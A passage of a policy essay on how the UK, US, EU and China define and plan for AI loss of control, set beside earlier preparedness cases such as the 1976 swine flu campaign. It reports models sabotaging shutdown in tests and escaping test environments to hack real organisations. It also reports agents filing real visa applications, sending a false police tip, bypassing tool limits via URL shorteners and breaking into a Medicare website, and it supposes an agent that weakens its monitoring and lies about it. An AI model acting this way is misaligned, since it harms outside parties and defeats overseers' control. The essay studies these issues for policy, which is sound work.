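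Hallett also blamed the way advice reached ministers. She found that advisers were not free enough to dissent and often suffered from groupthink, while ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Responsibility for emergencies was spread across institutions that she called "labyrinthine". The National (2024) reports that she called for a new strategy and a nationwide exercise at least every three years. It also reports that an estimated 230,000 people in Britain died after catching Covid-19.

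Officials had good reason to put influenza first, since it caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. But their only plan was for influenza, and Hallett concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. None of the five tests of adoption would have caught this mistake.

Hallett overstates the case when she calls the enormous cost of Covid-19 "proof" that spending on preparedness will be worth the money. She claims only that better preparation might have avoided some of that cost, and nobody knows how much. Judging preparedness by the disasters that happened is also a form of selection bias. In 1977, an American could have argued the opposite by pointing to the swine flu campaign, which prepared for a pandemic that never came.

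### The case that officials exaggerate threats

Some scholars think threat inflation is normal in security policy. The best known, the political scientist John Mueller, argued in *Overblown* (2006) that politicians and a "terrorism industry" had greatly exaggerated the danger from terrorists. Wright and Leitenberg made similar criticisms of American biodefence, and sceptics of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" still make them about cyberattacks. The cases above support some of the argument's three main premises better than others.

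*Advocates and agencies gain from alarm.* Several of Sencer's advisers had other reasons to want a big vaccination campaign. Reuel Stallones, the dean of a public health school, told Neustadt and Fineberg that he saw a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology", which he thought molecular biologists had pushed aside. But one of Sencer's staff thought there was "nothing in this for CDC except trouble", since the campaign would interrupt work on other diseases. Graham and Pry were defending their own commission when they warned of imminent attack. Some organisations also gain from calm, as the utilities did over EMP.

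Officials can be punished for overreacting to a threat and may escape punishment for neglecting one. During the 1976 swine flu scare, people believed that neglect would be punished more. Sencer wrote in a memo that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths, and a colleague imagined the scandal if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. But Sencer overreacted and lost his job. Neglect is punished only if the disaster arrives while the same people are still in office. For a very rare threat it probably won't, so an official who expects to move on in three years has good reason to do nothing. Hallett makes the related point that politicians are tempted to concentrate on the problem in front of them.

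The four cases contain little evidence that programmes continue after the reasons for them have gone. Officials stopped the swine flu campaign after two and a half months, and the Pentagon closed the EMP commission while its members protested that the danger had never been greater. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy did outlast its usefulness, but more from inattention than from anyone's wish to protect a budget.

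Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that officials should give less weight to what advocates tell them. Someone who profits from a warning may still be right, so officials would still need to check the evidence.

### When preparing for nothing makes sense

Defenders of preparation reply that a programme can be worth its cost even if the disaster never comes. Bartlett compared protection against EMP to insuring a house, which people do even though they don't expect a fire. The decision depends on the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do.

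The swine flu campaign provides an example. Take 2 percent, the low end of the advisers' private estimates, as the chance of a pandemic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it would have killed 50,000 Americans and that vaccinating everybody in advance would have saved half of them. The expected number of lives saved is

0.02 × 25,000 = 500.

If the threat had a 2 percent chance of occurring, the $135 million campaign would save an expected 500 lives, at $270,000 each. At 20 percent, the high end, it would save an expected 5,000 lives, at $27,000 each. So the campaign could have been a sensible purchase even with a 98 percent chance of being unnecessary.

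The same method can compare ways of preparing. Suppose the government had made the vaccine but waited for a second outbreak before using it, and that the delay would have cut the number of lives saved in a pandemic from 25,000 to 15,000. With a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, the expected number of lives saved falls from 500 to 300. But waiting gives a 98 percent chance that nobody is vaccinated needlessly. At the rate later observed, vaccinating all 213 million people would have meant about 2,100 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The better option depends on how many more people would die because of the delay, which Sencer's meeting never examined.

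This reply is weak because an advocate can justify almost anything by raising the estimate of harm. If an EMP attack would kill 270 million people, even a one-in-a-million chance each year means an expected 270 deaths a year, enough to support a sizeable programme. The same chance of a regional blackout lasting days would justify almost nothing. Bartlett's comparison with fire insurance has the same problem, because insurers know how often houses burn down and what they cost to rebuild, while there are no comparable figures for EMP attacks.

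Mueller also used this kind of arithmetic when he and the engineer Mark Stewart argued that the United States spent far too much on counterterrorism after 2001. The disagreement is about which numbers to use.

### Assumptions that people can check

The numbers behind a planning category are often guesses, so the category is useful only if officials write down their assumptions and say what would make them change course. Neustadt and Fineberg reached much the same conclusion in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their report on the 1976 swine flu program. Besides the danger of a pandemic, Sencer's plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough, that the public would accept the vaccine, that the states could deliver it in three months, and that Congress would not need to pass a law on liability. Several of these assumptions failed within months, but because nobody had listed them beforehand,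 their failure did not prompt anyone to reconsider the whole plan.

Sencer and his immediate superior were proud of refusing to estimate the probability of a pandemic, because they thought a number would be unscientific. As a result, President Ford had no way to tell in July whether the danger had fallen since March. As long as his advisers called a pandemic possible and its probability unknown, he had no grounds for stopping. Neustadt and Fineberg thought numbers would have helped mainly by making people who disagreed explain their reasons. Even without numbers, officials could have answered Alexander's question by agreeing on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, before anyone was vaccinated.

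Laboratory tests could settle part of the dispute over EMP. One academic critic assumed that a pulse must reach 15,000 volts per metre to damage equipment, while Graham and Pry say that some unprotected equipment has failed in tests at less than 1,000. Trump's order told officials to look for gaps in the test data. But laboratory tests can't show whether 90 percent of Americans would die, so they give nobody a reason to revise a plan based on that figure.

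British planners could have checked their reliance on influenza just as easily. MERS, a deadly coronavirus that can spread between people, appeared in 2012, a year after they published their strategy. If they had listed the appearance of another kind of virus as a reason to reopen the strategy, they would have had eight years to revise it before Covid-19.

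## How official documents define AI loss of control

Officials can act on an agreed trigger only if they can tell when it has happened. A flood is easy to identify, but AI loss of control is hard to identify because the definitions now in use disagree. It happened many times in 2026 under the broadest definition but has never happened under the narrowest.

A definition settles what people must report, who responds and when a plan starts. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, an article about industrial equipment, says that organisations start their plans for computer incidents only after someone identifies an incident as computer-related, and that many specialists take that to mean a data breach. If a fault damages machinery or injures people, the plan may never start. Reporting rules have the same weakness, because someone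 has to decide which events count. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the American standards institute, describes an incident report as a formal notice to a designated government body about a "qualifying" event.

A definition can also be too broad. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who reviewed definitions of loss of control for the AI safety lab Apollo Research, worry that officials will raise false alarms over minor failures and that people will then dismiss loss of control as remote and speculative. They found little help in other industries. In aviation, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in defence it can mean that an enemy has taken over a nuclear weapon.

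### The American "SI control incident"

The most precise official wording is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. (American agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since an order of 29 September.) The document concerns AI agents, which can act by themselves towards a goal, for example by browsing the web or running programs. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

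"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The term excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent will read. It also excludes a model that someone deliberately trained to misbehave on a secret signal.

The policies can be "explicit or implicit". An operator who asks an agent to fill in a practice form has implicitly told it to leave the real one alone. An incident can count even if it harms nobody outside the company and happens while the company is still developing or testing the agent. It can also count if the agent moves machinery, contacts strangers or spends money without permission, even if it never breaks into a computer.

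The agencies do not define "significant" alongside the other terms. They list severity scores as future work and, in the meantime, ask each organisation to set its own criteria. The omission is serious because two companies could see the same event and only one of them report it. Companies also have a reason to set a high threshold for reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, who wants to know what the company knew and when, as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure.

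The agencies also define "near-misses," events that did not become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that finds a way out of its test environment and stops there might qualify. Near-misses should be much more common than serious incidents, so investigators can use them to learn which safeguards keep failing before a failure does much damage.

The rest of the guidance consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages:

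| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. build technical limits on what agents can do; 2. get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. watch for unexpected activity; 4. check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. contain the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
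| Report | 8. coordinate with the people affected; 9. notify the government; 10. share information publicly |

Much of this is ordinary computer security, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. The advice specific to AI is that companies should expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently. Companies should also restrict the ways agents could secretly communicate, pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and hold drills. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model during tests, and want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

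### British, European and Californian wordings

A few days before the American guidance appeared, the British government published a much shorter definition. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Ministers were considering how to strengthen a computer security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from this and other risks, and how people could identify and report near-misses.

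The word "evade" suggests that the AI avoids detection or gets around a check. An agent that openly ignored an order to stop would arguably not be evading oversight, though most people would call that loss of control. The American definition would cover this case because the agent would be compromising a control. The government can still fix this gap if it writes the definition into law, since the current wording appears in a press release rather than a statute.

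The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, rather than as a kind of AI behaviour. Stix and colleagues read the code as allowing that people might later regain this ability. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce, so they need the definition before anything has gone wrong.

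California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. That clause requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

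These texts differ partly because they have different uses. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to consider abilities it still has but could lose. A law that imposes duties needs a threshold a court can recognise, and an injury is easier to recognise than a "significant" action. Engineers who want to learn from small failures need a low threshold, and the American agencies could set one because their guidance is voluntary.

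Researchers often set the threshold for loss of control much higher. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, describes systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, includes a similar condition. This higher threshold is closer to what most people fear, but it is a poor trigger for an emergency plan because much of the plan would be useless by the time officials knew the condition had been met.

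### Two proposed scales

A scale can avoid some of this trouble by giving small and large failures different names. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They borrowed a method intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts agree beforehand on what signs to look for.

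Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation of people, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right during training, and gradual drift in behaviour. The number and seriousness of the signs determine the warning level:

| Level | Colour | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | no signs anywhere |
| 1 | green | signs only in research or controlled tests |
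| 2 | yellow | isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | orange | similar incidents across different uses, or two signs in one system |
| 4 | red | widespread incidents, three signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | black | controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The colours resemble those of the American scale for computer incidents, which also runs from white to black. But IST's scale mostly describes the overall danger, as a terrorism threat level does. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied when they published it in February 2026. Much of their evidence came from experiments. In one by Palisade Research, OpenAI's older o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions later reduced such sabotage but did not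 eliminate it in every model tested.

Events the following summer exposed a gap in the scale, which assumes that tests stay inside the laboratory. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. These incidents belong at level 1 if they count as controlled tests. If they count as real use, the similar pattern at several companies points to level 3.

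Stix and colleagues took a different approach and graded outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, picked out 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). This gave them three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that American officials use for a national-level event.
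- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: damage of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, argues that confusing these degrees could make governments overreact to small failures and underprepare for large ones. This is persuasive, since a minor software failure and a threat to human survival need different plans. But the middle degree ranges from a costly national emergency to anything short of permanent catastrophe, so planners would have to divide it further before deciding how many staff or supplies to have ready.

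The method of placing scenarios is also shaky because Stix and colleagues used economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, which are different things. An AI that copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did nothing for a year would have cost very little so far, but it might be extremely hard to remove. They accept that none of their boundaries is exact.

### Two incidents of 2026

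Two cases from 2026 show how much the choice of definition matters. In one, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US visa application form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there, one in May and 19 in August.

The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported them to the government in October. The White House's AI task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that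 did not report an incident.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the cases the company found of this and similar behaviour had "minimal real-world impact", and that it considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

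In Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site held aggregate data on health spending (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 July, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) puts it in June. The agent reached both public and non-public files, but Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that it had seen personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The government may also have been slow, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries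 in Canberra.

A third test is a hypothetical case in which a company gives an agent a routine instruction, and the agent treats it as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. When asked, the agent falsely denies doing so. Nobody outside the company is harmed.

### What each definition catches

Applying each wording to the two real cases and the invented one gives the following results:

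| Definition | Visa applications | Medicare website | Weakened monitoring (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guidance | yes, if "significant" | yes, if nobody directed the break-in | yes |
| British wording | doubtful | doubtful | yes |
| EU code | no | no | a warning sign |
| California's SB 53 | no | no | only if it showed a higher risk of catastrophe |
| "No clear path to regaining control" | no | no | no |
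| IST's signs | perhaps a goal that only looked right in training | taking resources without permission | deception, perhaps scheming |
| Apollo's degrees | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation at most |

Whether the visa case qualifies depends on the meaning of "significant", which is undefined. Hoefer thinks the case looks much like the kind of incident the American agencies had in mind, because the model crossed from a practice exercise into a live government process. A company could reply that nobody processed the forms and nothing broke. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect this until late September. The tip is much worse if "significant" refers to consequences, since it could have sent detectives after the wrong person. But both models submitted a real form during a test, so the incidents are about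 equally serious if the word refers to the failure of control.

The visa case is a doubtful example of loss of control under the British wording because the model apparently made no attempt to hide. Its operators did not notice for weeks, but that does not mean the model evaded them. The same uncertainty applies to the Medicare agent.

The definitions differ most on the hypothetical case of weakened monitoring, which also bears most directly on loss of control. It harms nobody outside the company, so it ranks lowest on a scale based on damage. But if an agent can weaken the system that monitors it, its operators may not know what it does next. The American guidance handles this well because its criteria include whether an agent compromised human oversight, not only whether somebody was hurt.

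Neither of the real cases shows that people had lost the ability to correct the AI. An agent can break out of one task while its operators can still switch it off, so the American term "control incident" describes these cases better than "loss of control".

### Misuse, malfunction and cyberattack

If a criminal tells an agent to steal money and it does, that is misuse, because the agent followed an instruction. The line between misuse and loss of control is less clear when an agent is told to do one thing and does something similar instead. Suppose a tester tells an agent to break into a practice network, and it breaks into a real company's network by mistake. The American definition probably covers this, since the agent went outside the task its operator had set.

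A definition based on causes is also hard to apply during an incident. Responders may see an agent copying files and not know whether an attacker planted an instruction. They would have to study its records to find out, and they need to stop it first. Pentagon investigators had the same problem with the Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998. A plan that sends misuse to one agency and control incidents to another would have to alert both and sort out the cause later.

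Ordinary software failure, where American planning started, is the vaguest of the neighbouring categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides from a NIST workshop in May, quotes a federal plan that called for a response to be ready "if systems fail". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The October definition covers a much smaller group of incidents. It excludes an AI system that crashes or gives a doctor a wrong answer, because neither failure compromises any control.

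The visa case began with such a failure, when the practice form did not load. The model, not a person, chose the real site after its original task became impossible. This distinguishes the case from an ordinary bug, such as a test script that files real applications because a programmer typed the wrong address. Human error elsewhere does not rule out a control incident, since the American agencies list exploiting an accidental misconfiguration as an example of what one could involve.

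In one trivial case, Anthropic found that Claude had used web-address shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Claude did bypass a control, but if every such episode counts as an incident, the government will receive a great many reports. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would define loss of control even more broadly. Its list of qualifying behaviours includes acting "contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, covers ordinary bugs. The last item is unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity", but the harm requirement seems to apply only to that item.

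Stix and colleagues also allow for malfunctions, but more sensibly. They argue that a fault could cause a disaster even if the AI had no goals that conflicted with people's. If an AI cut off a power grid, whether it was scheming or broken would make little difference at first to the people restoring power, but it would matter later, when engineers tried to prevent another outage.

The American agencies call an event a control incident if an AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident if a computer or its information is the target. One event can be both. If nobody directed the Medicare break-in, it was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident in Australia, and each government or company might investigate only its own part. Police normally have to find a hacker, but here the company that built the agent may hold most of the evidence about what the agent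 did. The company also has its own interests at stake, which is a good argument for the tamper-resistant records that the American guidance recommends.

All these categories cover events that happen on a particular day. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report also distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. British planners would probably call this a chronic risk. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a research group that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies now relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. No agent acted without instructions when the companies made that choice, so they had no incident to report under the American definition.

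## Which government bodies now plan for AI failures

British, American, Chinese and European officials have all written about AI loss of control in official documents. Judging by the public record as of December 2026, none of the four governments passes all five tests of adoption. They have mostly named the danger and funded research on it. They have done much less to decide who would take charge of an incident or to practise for one.

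### AI in the British registers

AI entered Britain's National Risk Register in 2023, when the government wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities "but also a number of risks". Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* lists AI among the chronic risks that officials had already named, beside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, and criticises officials for not updating any of these risks.

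The UK Government published its first full assessment of chronic risks in July 2025 and gave AI four pages. It concentrated on the most capable models and warned that progress could outpace safety measures. It also covered biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, images of child abuse, lost jobs and lower income tax receipts. In most of these cases, a person misuses AI or an employer adopts it. The government also linked AI to two emergencies in the main register that require an attacker: a cyberattack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not mention AI systems that act outside human direction.

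They also did not score any chronic risks, because they thought probabilities work poorly for slow, interconnected problems. Instead, they held workshops on possible futures. They plan to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

On 20 February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to the exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister who replied, Dan Jarvis, did not say whether it would. He said that officials kept all risks under review, and pointed to a separate AI risk register held by the science and technology department (DSIT), which included loss of control.

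So someone in government had written scenarios, which the 2025 analysis did not contain. But DSIT has not published its register, so outsiders don't know what happens in the scenarios, how likely officials think they are, or whether there is a plan for responding to them.

The next national register appeared on 14 July 2026, and it has no entry for AI loss of control. Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the press release for the new edition, counts seven additions, although the official documents published that day name eight between them:

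- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems
- a "digital resilience failure", meaning a widespread computer outage
- a national disruption to data infrastructure
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network
- interference in democracy

The UK Government still classes AI as a chronic risk in its guide to the edition. It promises to watch how AI affects the other entries, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

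A full listing includes figures for likelihood and impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the three new cyberattack entries each have a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact, or 3 out of 5. Loss of control has no public figures for either.

Officials explained several of the changes by pointing to past events. They added the digital failure scenario after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024, and the water attack scenario after reported attacks on water companies. In July 2026 they had no comparable public example of loss of control over AI. An OpenAI agent had probably broken into the Australian Medicare website by then, but the public did not hear about it until September.

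Anyone who proposes an entry will also have to decide whether to score it as an attack or an accident. An agent that gets around its operator's controls has no human attacker behind it, and there is no long record of such accidents. Treating the agent as the attacker is probably more workable. Analysts could then use laboratory tests of what models can do and how often they misbehave, though an official would have to sign an estimate of the agent's intent.

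The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method behind the register, which may soon provide a chance to resolve this. It will apply the lessons starting in 2027 and is considering more than one scenario for each risk. Multiple scenarios would suit loss of control well, since the term covers both small failures and disasters.

The classified assessment may already go further than the public one. Officials were adding the attack on police systems to the classified version before it appeared in public.

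### Britain's plans for incidents with AI agents

The Cabinet Office also reported on its wider resilience plan on the day it published the register. That report's paragraph on AI covered jobs, deepfakes, cyberattacks and public trust, but left out loss of control.

Three months later, on 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced that two bodies were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents: the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations resist and recover from computer attacks, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Officials warned that such an incident "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed for, and that they would need new expertise to handle it. The worry is fair because a flood usually gives some warning and stays within a river basin, while copies of one agent can act in hundreds of organisations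 on the same afternoon.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was a request, because Britain does not license AI models and has no general power to stop a release.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, may give British ministers some new powers, and they are now considering strengthening it to deal with loss of control of AI. The bill would extend Britain's computer security rules to more of the companies that essential services depend on, such as data centres and outside IT providers, and would make them report serious incidents quickly. The original version did not cover companies simply because they train AI models. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital might have to report it, but the developer would not, even though it would hold the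 best records of what the agent did. The government says it will settle the details with legislators, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

It is also unclear which department is responsible for the threat. In February, the usual British rule for assigning responsibility pointed to DSIT. But the October announcement came from the Cabinet Office, the two bodies doing the work, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, not from DSIT, and it did not name a lead department. A Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads wider work on AI. The COBR Directorate, a Cabinet Office team formed in 2025 to manage national crises, would presumably coordinate the response to a severe incident, but it would have to borrow people who understand the technology.

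Britain has recently put a lot of effort into exercises on other threats. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, brought together central government, the devolved governments and local responders over three main days. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to take part in Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, an exercise on hybrid attacks against Britain, which combine methods such as sabotage and cyberattack. Its exact scenario is secret, so it could include an AI failure, but ministers have not announced an exercise on loss of control over AI.

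Britain does best on funding. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, reports a budget of £66 million a year. It spends part of this on studying how people can keep control of advanced models. In October it was testing the newest generation of them, after work with developers and the American government. Its budget is large for a research body of this kind but very small compared with what Britain spends on biological threats. The government has committed £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres, enough to fund the Institute for about 28 years, although the two sums are not strictly comparable because laboratories are expensive to build. The Institute only tests and advises, and nobody has published a budget for responding to an AI incident.

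### American bodies before the autumn of 2026

Congress told American officials to study catastrophic risks from new technology before AI appeared in Britain's risk registers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide. These included severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

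RAND's 2024 assessment treated AI as one of six dangers. RAND expected the risk from AI to grow over the following decade and thought AI could also make some of the other dangers worse. Asteroids and AI are an odd pair for one document, because the rate of asteroid impacts will be much the same in a hundred years, while each new generation of models may change the risk of losing control of AI. Under the act, a new assessment is due only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI, though reasonable for supervolcanoes.

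The act also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and a national exercise to test it. Both would be somewhat useful in an AI disaster, but finding a runaway AI agent and shutting it down would fall outside FEMA's role.

A later defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the country's second-highest military officer lead it. Congress took the unusual step of asking the committee to plan for systems more capable than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and to propose how the armed forces should adopt them, oversee them and limit the risks. Its report is due by the end of January 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year. The committee deals with the Pentagon's own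 use of AI, not with incidents in civilian life.

Testing falls mainly to a small centre at NIST, the standards institute. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department's examples did not include loss of control, though NIST helped write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, while NASA's planetary defence programme received nearly sixteen times as much in 2019.

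The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. The centre mostly helps to protect American AI systems from theft and attack, and its budget is secret. In June 2026, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* expanded the agency's part in AI policy and warned of "new national security considerations" from advanced AI. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see new models before release. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models are advanced enough to qualify. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify.

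Keeping such a test secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark measures anything related to loss of control, such as a model's ability to escape a test environment, or only its skill at hacking. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

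In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies on security incidents involving AI systems. The exercises dealt mainly with attackers, so they tested part of what responding to a loss of control over an AI system would require, such as sharing information quickly between a company and the government. A scenario in which an AI agent acted without anyone directing it would have raised different questions, starting with whether the company should switch the agent off and lose evidence.

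### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the name "Super Intelligence" applies across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order.

At about the same time, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge Trump has called "morally binding". He then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* links to his meeting with company leaders the week before. Its first job is to put the accord into practice with six developers of the most advanced models. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the companies may also be allowed to set up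 a self-regulatory organisation, which would write safety and security standards for its members.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force and would decide whether to allow this. He knows the model well because he used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Self-regulation has some advantages for AI, since the companies have most of the expertise and could change their standards faster than Congress could change a law. But the members would decide which of their own failures to count. The Commission has the legal power to overrule the stockbrokers' organisation, while the Force has no such power over AI companies.

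The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027, about two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due. Clayton leads the Force with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. He also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

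At the meeting the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The first part will cover cybersecurity and essential infrastructure, and the second will cover biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses. The third is "model control and accountability", the closest the Force has come to putting loss of control on its agenda. If the advisers interpret "control" to include loss of control, their report could become the first American assessment of that threat since RAND's, with the incidents of 2026 as evidence. But they could instead take it to mean legal responsibility for a model, and say little about models that act without instructions.

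Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system for companies to report incidents. According to Stan, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) and other issues. Most of that list describes people attacking or misusing a model. An agent that misbehaved by itself might have to be reported under "other issues", even though this is what happened in the Force's first case, when an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

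The Force's leaders told companies that late reports "will not be tolerated", but according to the White House, they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. For now, the reporting system depends on companies' goodwill and their wish to stay on good terms with the administration. That may work while six companies matter most and their chief executives have just signed a pledge. It would work less well with a developer that had not signed, or one that expected a lawsuit if it told the truth.

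With Clayton in charge, the Force has more political weight than the small centre at NIST, and it gives companies one obvious place to report. This is real progress by the test of ownership, but setting policy and collecting reports is different from commanding a response. If an AI agent were loose in several companies' networks, CISA could help the victims, the FBI could investigate, the NSA could supply experts and the Force could demand an explanation. No public document puts any one of them in charge, a gap that the Pentagon's network defences also had until 1998.

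### China and the European Union

In February 2025, China's leaders issued a National Emergency Response Plan that includes AI security among the subjects officials must prepare for. This is a significant step, at least on paper, because in most countries different people handle AI policy and disaster planning. But the plan is general and does not describe what an AI emergency would look like.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate text that a national standards committee published in 2024, is much more explicit about loss of control. It warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. British and American planning documents have rarely been so direct. However, the framework is guidance, not law, and most of the rules that China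 enforces on AI companies concern content, data and the labelling of AI-generated material.

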